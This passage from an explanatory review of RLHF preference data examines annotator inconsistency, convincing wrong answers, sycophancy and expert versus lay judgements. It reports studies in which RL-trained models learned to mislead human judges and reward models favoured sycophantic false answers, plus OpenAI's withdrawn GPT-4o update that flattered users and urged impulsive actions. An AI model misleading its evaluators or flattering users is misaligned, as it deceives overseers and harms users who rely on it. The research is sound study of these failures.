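The annotators also picked a reason for each choice from a short list, such as "More Accurate" or "More Concise". The link between these reasons and agreement was just short of statistically significant (p = 0.055), so the reasons gave little clear information about why annotators disagreed. The blurred text made reading slower and less natural, and annotators may skip more or less of a response when they can see all of it at once.

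### Four kinds of response

A changed choice may reflect a weak or forgotten preference, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some annotators have no preference. They draw on research into opinion surveys, in particular a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse. Converse found that people's answers on several political issues, given months apart, were so weakly related that many people seemed to have no opinion.

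They divide annotators' responses into four kinds and illustrate them with cases in which a PRISM annotator rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once:

| Kind | What it means | Example | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but answers anyway | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
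| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The task or a lapse in reading produced the answer | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator holds a real view, though it may not be settled | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

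Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks. Repeating a question tests for non-attitudes, and rewording it tests for constructed preferences. Reversing the order of two responses can expose annotators who are taking shortcuts. Comparing an annotator's answers to different items about the same value, such as privacy, tests whether those answers form a coherent view.

None of these checks will catch an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developers meant "practical". Finding that kind of mismatch requires interviewing annotators or comparing how different groups use the same word.

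### How well the evidence supports the four kinds

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 repeats from PRISM as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement artifacts and one genuine preference. They selected only repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so these numbers don't show how common each kind is among all ratings. They estimate that annotators were inconsistent in 20% of near-duplicate pairs in the main analysis and about 55% in a wider check.

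The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of generic exchanges as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that the classification is interpretive, but they present the link between content and category as support for it, even though some of that link follows from how they assigned the categories.

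The greeting's scores may also have varied because PRISM annotators rated several opening answers together. "Hi there! How can I help you today?" might get 100 beside three poor answers and 50 beside a warmer one. The researchers matched the prompt, response and model, but not the other answers on the screen, so changes in those answers could explain some of the differences even if every annotator had a preference.

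The evidence on wording comes from PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings from the first section. One annotator gave a score of 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and a score of 0 to a differently worded request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. On average, annotators scored the second wording 15 points lower. That looks like a systematic effect if the two requests are equivalent. A single researcher judged that they are, and only three pairs of prompts were meant to be equivalent.

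### Removing the inconsistent annotators

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, as noted earlier. They didn't identify those annotators from repeated choices. Instead, they grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme:

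$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within a theme}}{\text{average variance of random groups of their ratings}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. But an annotator might rate one privacy question harmless and another very dangerous, and repeat both ratings whenever shown the questions again. This annotator would have a high ratio and perfect test–retest agreement.

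The scale's upper limit may partly explain the finding that consistent annotators rate prompts as more harmful. Strict annotators who score nearly every prompt in a dangerous theme close to 100 have little room to vary, which can make them look consistent.

A simulation in an appendix repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the whole group's verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Removing a random half would probably flip some close verdicts too, but the simulation didn't include that comparison. The choice of annotators therefore affects the verdict, but it is unknown whether filtering by this ratio gives better verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

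The researchers found that the ratio varied smoothly across annotators, with no separate group of bad ones, and that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted it. Developers are therefore unlikely to solve the problem by recruiting different annotators or removing a few.

### Whether a choice made 75% of the time is a preference

Defenders of standard reward modelling can reply that preferences don't have to be stable. If an annotator chooses A over B 75% of the time, they have a weak preference for A. The Bradley–Terry model represents this with a margin of 1.10, even though the annotator would make the same choice twice only 62.5% of the time.

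Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be defensible. They object that the same noise model doesn't separate it from cases where the annotator has no preference at all, or where the choice depends on something irrelevant, such as the wording of the question.

If annotators who have no preference choose at random, their labels do limited damage because they only shrink the margins between responses. The labels do more harm when these annotators rely on a shortcut, such as choosing the longer response.

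The objection is stronger in the second case. Suppose an annotator always chooses A when asked which response is more thorough, and chooses A half the time when asked which is better. If the developers use each wording equally often, A wins 75% of the time. If they use "more thorough" for 80% of the labels, A wins 90%. A's margin then depends on how often the developers use each wording, and the earlier test for wording effects can reveal this.

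A simple repeat test can't always distinguish a weak preference from none. An annotator who chooses their favourite 75% of the time on every pair repeats 62.5% of their choices. So does one who is certain about a quarter of the pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. A third showing doesn't help, because both annotators would choose the same response all three times on 44% of pairs. The patterns differ only from the fourth showing:

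| Choices over four showings | Weak preference on every pair | Certain on a quarter, no preference on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Same response all four times | 32% | 34% |
| Three to one | 47% | 38% |
| Two to two | 21% | 28% |

Telling these patterns apart reliably takes about 220 pairs, each shown four times, and annotators would begin to remember the pairs. It is more practical to decide in advance which pairs are likely to produce no preference, such as exchanges of greetings, and compare their test–retest agreement with that of the other pairs. Agreement near 50% on the greetings and well above 50% on the other pairs would support leaving the greetings out.

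## Measuring how often convincing wrong answers win

An annotator can consistently prefer a false answer, and a repeat test won't reveal the error. To measure how often this happens, researchers need pairs of answers where they know which one is correct and the annotator doesn't.

### When only a minority spots the error

Suppose annotators compare a correct answer with a wrong one that reads better. A share *q* of them spot the error and choose the correct answer. The rest go by how the answers read, and choose the wrong one 70% of the time. The wrong answer then wins this share of the labels:

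$$P(\text{wrong answer chosen}) = 0.7\,(1-q)$$

The wrong answer wins a majority when 0.7(1 − *q*) is more than 0.5, where *q* is the share of annotators who spot the error. This happens when *q* is below about 29%.

| Annotators who spot the error | Wrong answer chosen | Its margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | +0.85 |
| 10% | 63% | +0.53 |
| 20% | 56% | +0.24 |
| 29% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 42% | −0.32 |
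| 60% | 28% | −0.94 |

Extra labels help above the threshold and hurt below it. The next table gives the chance that a majority vote picks the wrong answer.

| Annotators per pair | If 20% spot the error | If 40% spot the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 61% | 35% |
| 25 | 73% | 21% |
| 101 | 89% | 5% |

The threshold depends on how often annotators who miss the error choose the wrong answer. If they do so with probability *f*, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2*f*), which is 17% when *f* is 60% and 44% when *f* is 90%. When *f* is 50%, as with random guessing, the wrong answer can't win a majority if anyone spots the error.

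An average over many pairs can hide a subset in which wrong answers usually win. Suppose 60% of annotators spot the error in half of the pairs and only 10% spot it in the other half. Suppose also that annotators who spot the error always choose the correct answer, while those who miss it choose the wrong one 70% of the time. Correct answers then win about 55% of all labels, but wrong answers win 63% of the labels on the harder half, and a reward model trained on those pairs learns to score that kind of answer higher. Researchers should therefore report results by pair or by difficulty.

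### Building the test

Good material includes reading passages with agreed answers, thoroughly tested programs, and common misconceptions that an expert has checked. The wrong answer should be at least as well written as the correct one, since a clumsy wrong answer would lose anyway. Annotators should work with their usual instructions, tools and deadlines, and shouldn't know which pairs belong to the test.

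A single comparison can't show how many annotators noticed the error. If the wrong answer wins 42% of the time, perhaps 40% noticed and the rest chose it 70% of the time. Or perhaps only 16% noticed and the rest were evenly split.

An edited pair can distinguish these cases. The researcher corrects the error in the attractive answer, changes nothing else, and has other annotators compare it with the same rival. Suppose the corrected version wins 70% of the time and the wrong version 42%. If annotators who miss the error choose as though it weren't there, then

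$$1-q=\frac{0.42}{0.70}=0.60$$

and 40% of annotators noticed. The estimate will be too low if some of them notice the error but consider it minor. About 50 independent judgements of each version are enough to detect a drop this large, but they should cover many questions, because any one error may be unusually easy to spot.

A wrong answer can win because annotators don't notice the error, don't check a claim they could have, or like an answer that agrees with someone. Published experiments address all three causes, though most mix at least two.

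### Errors that annotators don't notice

A confident tone seems to make errors harder to notice. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They used hidden instructions to request an authoritative tone in some responses and a cautious, uncertain one in others. Annotators recruited through Prolific marked the errors in each response and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample themselves.

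| Tone | Responses with factual errors, according to annotators | According to the researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Annotators found the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, where the researchers found the most. The ratio is only a rough catch rate, because annotators may have marked some correct statements as errors. The researchers' sample was also small. Their percentages fit 12 errors in 59 responses, 6 in 48 and 14 in 57, so the real error rates for the two tones may not differ. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so tone wasn't the only difference.

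Merging the marks also lowered the catch rate. Hosking and colleagues collected about four judgements per response and took the most common one, so an error that only one annotator noticed was not counted. If annotators worked independently and all errors were equally easy to see, the ratios correspond to individual catch rates of about 30% with no instruction, 55% for a cautious tone and 19% for an authoritative one. The threshold in the worked example was 29%. These annotators were also asked about factual errors, and annotators who only choose the better response may notice fewer.

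A separate group scored the overall quality of each response from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. These scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the response sounded. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that better responses may sound more assertive, but the result fits the penalty for expressed uncertainty in HH-RLHF. In an earlier experiment with 900 responses, refusals lowered the quality score most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect.

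Annotators' overall impressions also affected which errors they reported. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although being off topic does not make a response less accurate. Annotators may assume that a response they dislike contains mistakes, and may not look for mistakes in one they like.

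Asking annotators to check a response for errors before they score its quality can help. Annotators who had just done this gave scores that reflected the errors more closely than the scores of annotators who hadn't.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test with pairs of responses in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from the TruthfulQA question set and a podcast about health myths, and the rest from GPT-4. In each prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. One response corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed. To make the agreeing response as persuasive as they could, the researchers told a model to write subtly deceptive paragraphs, generated 4,096 for each misconception, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

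Five annotators judged each pair without looking anything up, making 1,330 comparisons in total. They usually preferred the truthful response, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, showed a similar weakness, scoring the false response higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. When the truthful response was only a short line such as "I don't think that's right", it scored the false one higher 95% of the time across all misconceptions.

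That last result partly reflects a reasonable preference for explanations over bare denials. A developer who wants truthful responses to win needs pairs in which the truthful response is also informative.

The annotators were not the users who held the false beliefs, so the false responses didn't flatter them, though some annotators may have shared the misconceptions. The instructions also didn't allow them to check the responses' claims. The experiment therefore mostly measures whether people can recognise a false argument from what they already know. The task was probably harder than ordinary annotation because the researchers selected the false responses heavily for persuasiveness.

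Sharma and colleagues defined difficulty by the probability that Claude 2 gave to each misconception being true. That probability was below 1% for 76% of the misconceptions, so most of the eight difficulty levels distinguish among statements that the model firmly rejected. The hardest level mixes clear errors, such as the claim that every non-constant polynomial has a real root, with claims that people could reasonably dispute, such as that diets are worse now because of processed food. An annotator who sides with the user on diets hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and the researchers accept that some of the "misconceptions" may be true. Such items may explain some of the decline in annotators' preference for corrections as difficulty rises.

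### Errors that annotators don't check

Annotators can overlook an error that a quick search would have revealed. Hosking and colleagues paid annotators £0.60 for each pair of responses they checked for errors, and median earnings were more than £13 an hour. At that rate, an annotator spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error, much less time than it would have taken to look up every factual claim.

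In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured people's judgement under time limits. In a reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was correct, with help from a model's answer and its argument. In a programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Participants earned more for correct judgements. For each task, the researchers compared a model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning.

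| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that participants accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

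Approval rose although the outputs were correct only slightly more often. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. After the model was trained with the first reward model, participants judged its answers on the reading task less accurately than they would have by chance.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly fifteen minutes to read. In three minutes, a participant could read perhaps a fifth of a passage and had to rely on the model's argument for the rest. Wen and colleagues found that participants used the full three minutes both before and after training. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, so a drop in effort doesn't explain their extra mistakes. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of people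 in the two reading settings and for 90% in programming, so a few gullible participants don't explain the increase either.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what the experiment shows about RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they report that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions became unanswerable, and that the reward models were not given the passages. Under those conditions, a model can learn to sound right but not to answer correctly. They re-ran the setting that used Arena votes with full passages, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had not improved.

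The missing text may not be the whole explanation. When the critics cut the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or re-run the programming task, where the cuts affected about a third of the prompts.

Their critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such misleading outputs, but it doesn't change how participants judged the outputs they saw. Even before the disputed training, participants accepted 30% to 47% of the wrong ones. They gave yes-or-no judgements of one output at a time, so the figures don't translate directly into preference labels. But an annotator who can't tell that an answer is wrong has no reason to mark it down in a comparison.

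Having more time doesn't guarantee that people will check an answer better. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first said how likely each answer was to be correct, then saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. Half also received AI-written suggestions for what to look up.

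The AI's answers were right 75% of the time. After their research, participants were right 74% of the time without the AI's suggestions and 73% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Trusting every AI answer would have made someone right slightly more often and saved about sixteen hours.

Researching a question made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. Some said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI. One participant, who had struggled with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

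Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right. Suppose research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who is 75% confident in an answer and finds nothing against it should become 81% confident. But confidence in the exposed answers should fall to almost zero, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that participants gave too much weight to weak support or too little to contrary evidence. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. However, the wrong answers came from only twelve questions, and experts judged that only 39% of the AI's suggestions would steer a non-expert towards the correct answer. The available material may therefore have been misleading, in addition to any bias in how participants read it.

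Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people who could talk to an AI outperformed both the AI and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the AI, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the AI. This strategy raises accuracy but catches few of the AI's mistakes on topics the person doesn't know. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, people who always trust it will usually be right but will miss the 5% of answers that are wrong. Current models are right far more often than the ones in these experiments, so annotators have more reason to trust them and less practice at spotting their mistakes.

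Seeing an AI's verdict before judging can have a similar effect. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites several experiments in which people who saw an AI's answer first tended to conform to it, even when it was demonstrably wrong. The paper proposes rewarding annotators for finding errors in AI outputs during their normal work. NVIDIA's ban on AI tools avoids this problem, but annotators can still be swayed by a persuasive response itself.

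### When a label replaces checking

People who can't judge an answer may rely on who seems to have written it. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 40 people without medical backgrounds to rate their trust in answers to health questions from 1 to 5. Health professionals wrote half of the answers, and GPT-4o wrote the other half. The researchers labelled each answer as human-written or AI-generated, whether or not that was true, and no participant saw the same answer under both labels.

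| Actual writer | Labelled human-written | Labelled AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Health professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

Labeling an answer as human-written raised its score by 0.13 points on average. The actual writer had a larger effect, with GPT-4o's answers scoring 0.23 points higher than the professionals' answers. Participants therefore responded to both the label and the text. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at the label more often when it named a human, and at the answer more often when the label named an AI. Sun and colleagues interpret this as closer scrutiny of text from a less trusted source.

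The experiment collected trust ratings, not preferences between two answers, and didn't test whether the label made people miss errors. As a rough guide, if people chose whichever answer they trusted more, a gap of 0.13 with this spread of ratings would mean that the more trusted kind of answer won about 56% of comparisons.

*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) found the same two patterns in a survey of 142 people, who trusted answers more when AI had written them and when they were labelled as human-written. The evidence on AI judges is less consistent. Sun and colleagues found a label effect in all eight models they tested, while *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels swayed people's judgements of faulty arguments more than language models' judgements.

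Annotators rarely see a response's source labeled, but some preference datasets compare AI responses with human-written references, and annotators may guess which is which. Responses can also include signs of authority, such as citations. To test whether annotators rely on these instead of checking the answer, a researcher can add an invented reference to a wrong answer and see whether it wins more often. Adding headings or bold text instead would show whether formatting has the same effect. Making the same additions to correct answers shows whether annotators like the additions themselves or whether the additions mainly help errors go unnoticed.

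### Liking agreement

An annotator may prefer an answer they know or suspect is wrong because it agrees with the user. Observational data give this idea some support. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to see which features predicted the annotators' choices.

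Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response annotators preferred, though an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

However, users are often right, and a response that respects what they want is often the better one. A regression can't separate a preference for agreement itself from a preference for justified agreement unless it includes a measure of whether the user's claim is correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined votes from Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, using a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating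 on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

This finding is much weaker than the claim that preference labels teach flattery in general. It also fits the edited pairs described earlier, in which annotators chose the sycophantic version about half the time. Annotators may favour agreement on some topics and penalise it on others, and an average over a whole dataset would hide both effects.

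Annotators usually judge other people's conversations, whereas users who rate their own have a more personal reason to enjoy agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on such ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

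The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift.

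A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal takes 1 point from a flattering response and the thumbs data add 3. If the thumbs data make up 10% of the total reward, the response loses 0.6 points overall. At 30%, it gains 0.2, so training begins to encourage the flattery it used to discourage. OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights.

The checks before release also missed the model's sycophancy. In small user trials, the new model did well on measures including thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because users had reacted positively. It later called this the wrong decision. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

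The episode is good evidence that user approval can reward behaviour that the developers don't want, but it is weaker evidence about annotators. A user gives a thumbs-up to a single response they received, while an annotator follows written guidelines to compare two responses to someone else's prompt. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so its account doesn't establish how much of the shift came from the thumbs data.

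### Finding out which cause is at work

The remedy depends on why annotators choose the wrong answer. If they lack the knowledge to recognise an error, experts may need to replace them. If they don't check, they may only need more time or a better source. Neither change helps if they see the error and choose the agreeable answer anyway.

A researcher can assign annotators at random to versions of the task that remove one obstacle at a time. All versions use the same pairs, in which a user states a false belief, one response corrects it and the other agrees. The results here are invented:

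| Version of the task | Wrong answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 60% |
| Annotators must read a reliable source first | 45% |
| Annotators read the source, and a note points out the error | 15% |
| As above, but the user asks a neutral question | 5% |

Reading the source lowers the wrong answer's share by 15 points, so that much was due to not checking. The note lowers it by another 30 points, because some annotators had read the source but still missed the mistake. Removing the user's belief from the prompt lowers it by 10 more, which suggests that annotators were rewarding agreement. The remaining 5% may reflect style or random error.

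The note may also make annotators feel the researcher expects a particular choice. To limit this, the researcher can add equally prominent notes confirming true statements in other pairs.

The test for agreement should include users who are right. Otherwise, an annotator who prefers contradiction would look admirably resistant to flattery. Suppose the correct answer wins 88% of the time when the user already believes it and 68% when the user believes the wrong answer. In log-odds, these are 1.99 and 0.75. As with a position effect, agreement helps the correct answer in one case and hurts it in the other:

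$$\text{effect of agreement}=\frac{1.99-0.75}{2}=0.62$$

When no belief is stated, the correct answer should win about 80% of the time. About 70 independent judgements in each condition would be enough to detect a difference of this size.

An annotator who prefers an answer that agrees with the user may do so because they share the user's belief. Researchers can ask annotators about the topic in a separate session, with other questions in between, and then estimate the preference separately for those who share the user's belief and those who don't. Shared belief is the likelier explanation if only the first group favours the agreeable answer, but if both groups do, annotators are probably rewarding agreement itself. Developers who train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings should also run the test on users, with each person judging replies to their own messages.

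## What expert annotators judge differently

When annotators miss errors because they don't know the subject, developers can hire people who do. A doctor comparing two medical answers may notice a dangerous dose that other annotators overlook. Doctors may also care more than other annotators about a missing warning and less about a friendly tone, even when everyone has noticed both. They may agree with one another more often, too, which would make their labels less noisy. Developers who pay for experts should check which of these benefits they are getting.

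### Giving both groups the same pairs

Each test starts with experts and non-experts judging the same pairs under the same instructions. To compare how well the two groups detect errors, the researcher can estimate the share of each group that noticed an error. The previous section's test does this by comparing the win rates of a wrong answer and its corrected version.

To compare priorities, the researcher has to remove the difference in knowledge by pointing out the error to everyone. The results here are invented:

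| Version of the task | Experts choosing the accurate response | Non-experts choosing it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
| A note points out the error | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

The note closes 20 points of the 30-point gap, so most of the gap came from errors that non-experts had missed. The other 10 points suggest that experts give accuracy more weight. Anyone can see features such as length, so a regression can estimate how much weight each group gives to length without a note.

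Agreement within each group is also comparable only on the same pairs, because experts who receive the hardest questions will seem to disagree more.

The number of experts matters as well as the number of judgements. Detecting a difference between a 60% preference and a 50% preference takes about 390 independent judgements from each group. If three doctors supply all 390 judgements for the expert group, the result mostly reflects their individual tastes.

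### Where their choices differ

In fiction, the two groups can reach opposite verdicts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 readers from leading graduate writing programmes in the United States and 516 general readers with college degrees. Both groups compared short passages without knowing who had written them. In each pair, a trained writer had written one passage and an AI model the other, both imitating the same well-known author. The paper reports odds ratios, which convert to these shares:

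| How the AI learned the author's style | Question | Trained writers choosing AI | General readers choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples | Better writing | 27% | 57% |
| Instructions and examples | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Further training on the author's books | Better writing | 58% | 70% |
| Further training on the author's books | Closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

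Based on the first row, a reward model trained on the writers' labels would learn to score the AI passages about 1.0 lower than the human ones, while one trained on the general readers' labels would learn to score them 0.3 higher.

The writers marked down passages that detection software recognised as AI-generated, while general readers did not. Clichés and similar habits of style accounted for about 16% of that penalty. Further training removed most of the signs that the software detected, and the writers then preferred the AI passages too. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), the gap between experts and lay readers on writing quality similarly fell from 38.7 points to 6.7. However, the expert readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study had also written the human passages. None of them judged their own work, but they may have favoured a style that their programmes teach.

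*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also found that, when judging fiction, a group of mostly lay readers gave more weight to readability and varied vocabulary, while a group of mostly experts gave more weight to themes, expressive style and emotional development.

Choices can differ even within one profession. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors compared answers to 100 written cases, one from AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, and the other from an ophthalmologist. Consultants, the most senior doctors, chose the AI's answer 36% of the time, fellows 55% and residents 67%.

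Weaker diagnostic skill doesn't explain the residents' preference, since they had put the correct diagnosis first in 90% of cases before seeing any AI output, compared with 83% for consultants. Sevgi and colleagues suggest that residents liked the AI's comprehensive answers and consultants wanted more focused ones. But with only three doctors in each grade, one person's taste could account for much of the difference. The doctors had also studied a structured version of the AI's answer to each case beforehand, so some may have recognised its content.

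Experts and ordinary users seem to agree more when they can test the answer. *BigCodeArena* (2025) collects votes on AI-written programs that people can run. Two programmers with more than five years' experience ran the programs from 470 conversations and cast their own votes. They agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time and with each other 83.2% of the time, so they differed from the original voters about as often as from each other. Running a program can reveal errors that are hard to see in the code, although some of the original voters may also have been skilled programmers.

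The quality of emotional support is harder to test. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts and crowdworkers labelled the same supportive conversations. In 48% of the conversations where experts considered the replies dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The 48% depends partly on how many crowdworkers judged each conversation, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one dissenter.

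### What clinicians reward in medical answers

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons in which more than 700 clinicians in over 28 countries judged medical answers from 13 AI models. The clinicians couldn't see the models' names. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria including accuracy and harmlessness, with negative scores for misleading or unsafe content.

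For 5,168 of the comparisons, the researchers could set a clinician's choice beside that clinician's own scores for both answers:

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

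In a study by Elhassan and colleagues, clinicians chose the more accurate answer 97% of the time when accuracy scores differed, and the more harmless one 93% of the time when harmlessness scores differed. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of these criteria, so either something else decided the choice or the five-point scale was too coarse to record the difference. The researchers conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety, partly because the chosen answer was no more harmless than the other in 46% of comparisons, but most of those were ties.

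These figures probably make the preferences look better than they are. A clinician who missed an error would have missed it both when choosing an answer and when scoring it. Clinicians may also have given higher scores to answers they already liked, as annotators did in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. The analysis therefore shows how clinicians weigh the errors they notice, but not how many they overlook.

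The preferred answers were longer on average. To see how much presentation mattered, the researchers predicted the choices from different groups of features. They measured the fit with a pseudo-R², where 0 means the features don't help predict the choices and 1 means they predict them perfectly.

| Features in the regression | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
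| Refusals and advice to seek urgent care | 0.0002 |
| All features | 0.731 |

Elhassan and colleagues report that length, clarity and completeness, which they call "surface" features, explain slightly more of clinicians' preferences than accuracy and harmlessness do. The two groups overlap heavily. Adding the surface features to accuracy and harmlessness raises the fit by 0.180, while adding accuracy and harmlessness to the surface features raises it by 0.143. In medicine, completeness also affects safety, because an answer that leaves out a warning sign may be dangerous. The researchers don't report a separate weight for length, so clinicians may have been rewarding extra information rather than extra words.

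Longer answers also failed more often, with negative accuracy scores in about 50% of ratings compared with 24% for shorter ones. Harder questions may have produced both longer answers and more mistakes, so this doesn't establish that length hid the errors. Failure rates were also higher for longer case descriptions.

The ranking of models is weaker evidence. The most preferred model received negative harmlessness scores in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up. One chart in the paper gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and these negative scores, but the scores listed for 12 models give a correlation close to zero. The models also answered different mixes of questions, and only some of them had to interpret images such as heart traces.

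The study included no non-experts, so it can't show whether clinicians are less influenced by polish than other people. Expertise doesn't seem to stop people from favouring longer answers, since the lawyers in JudgmentBench also chose the answer intended to be weaker more often when it was longer. However, the eye consultants seem to have preferred the more focused answer, so not all experts favour length.

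### How often experts agree with one another

Experts sometimes agree with each other much more than other annotators do. The trained writers in the fiction study had a kappa of 0.41 on which passage was better written, which is still modest, while general readers had 0.08. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.51 between two physicians who checked whether medical answers met specific criteria. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies, and their kappa ranged from 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user to 0.40 on a factor called Endorse.

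*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found even lower agreement among psychiatrists. Three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 AI responses about mental health on eight factors. Differences between the responses accounted for 9% to 30% of the variation in ratings, compared with 24% for ordinary readers in Broukhim and colleagues' study, which used different tasks. Prompts about suicidal thoughts produced some of the most disagreement.

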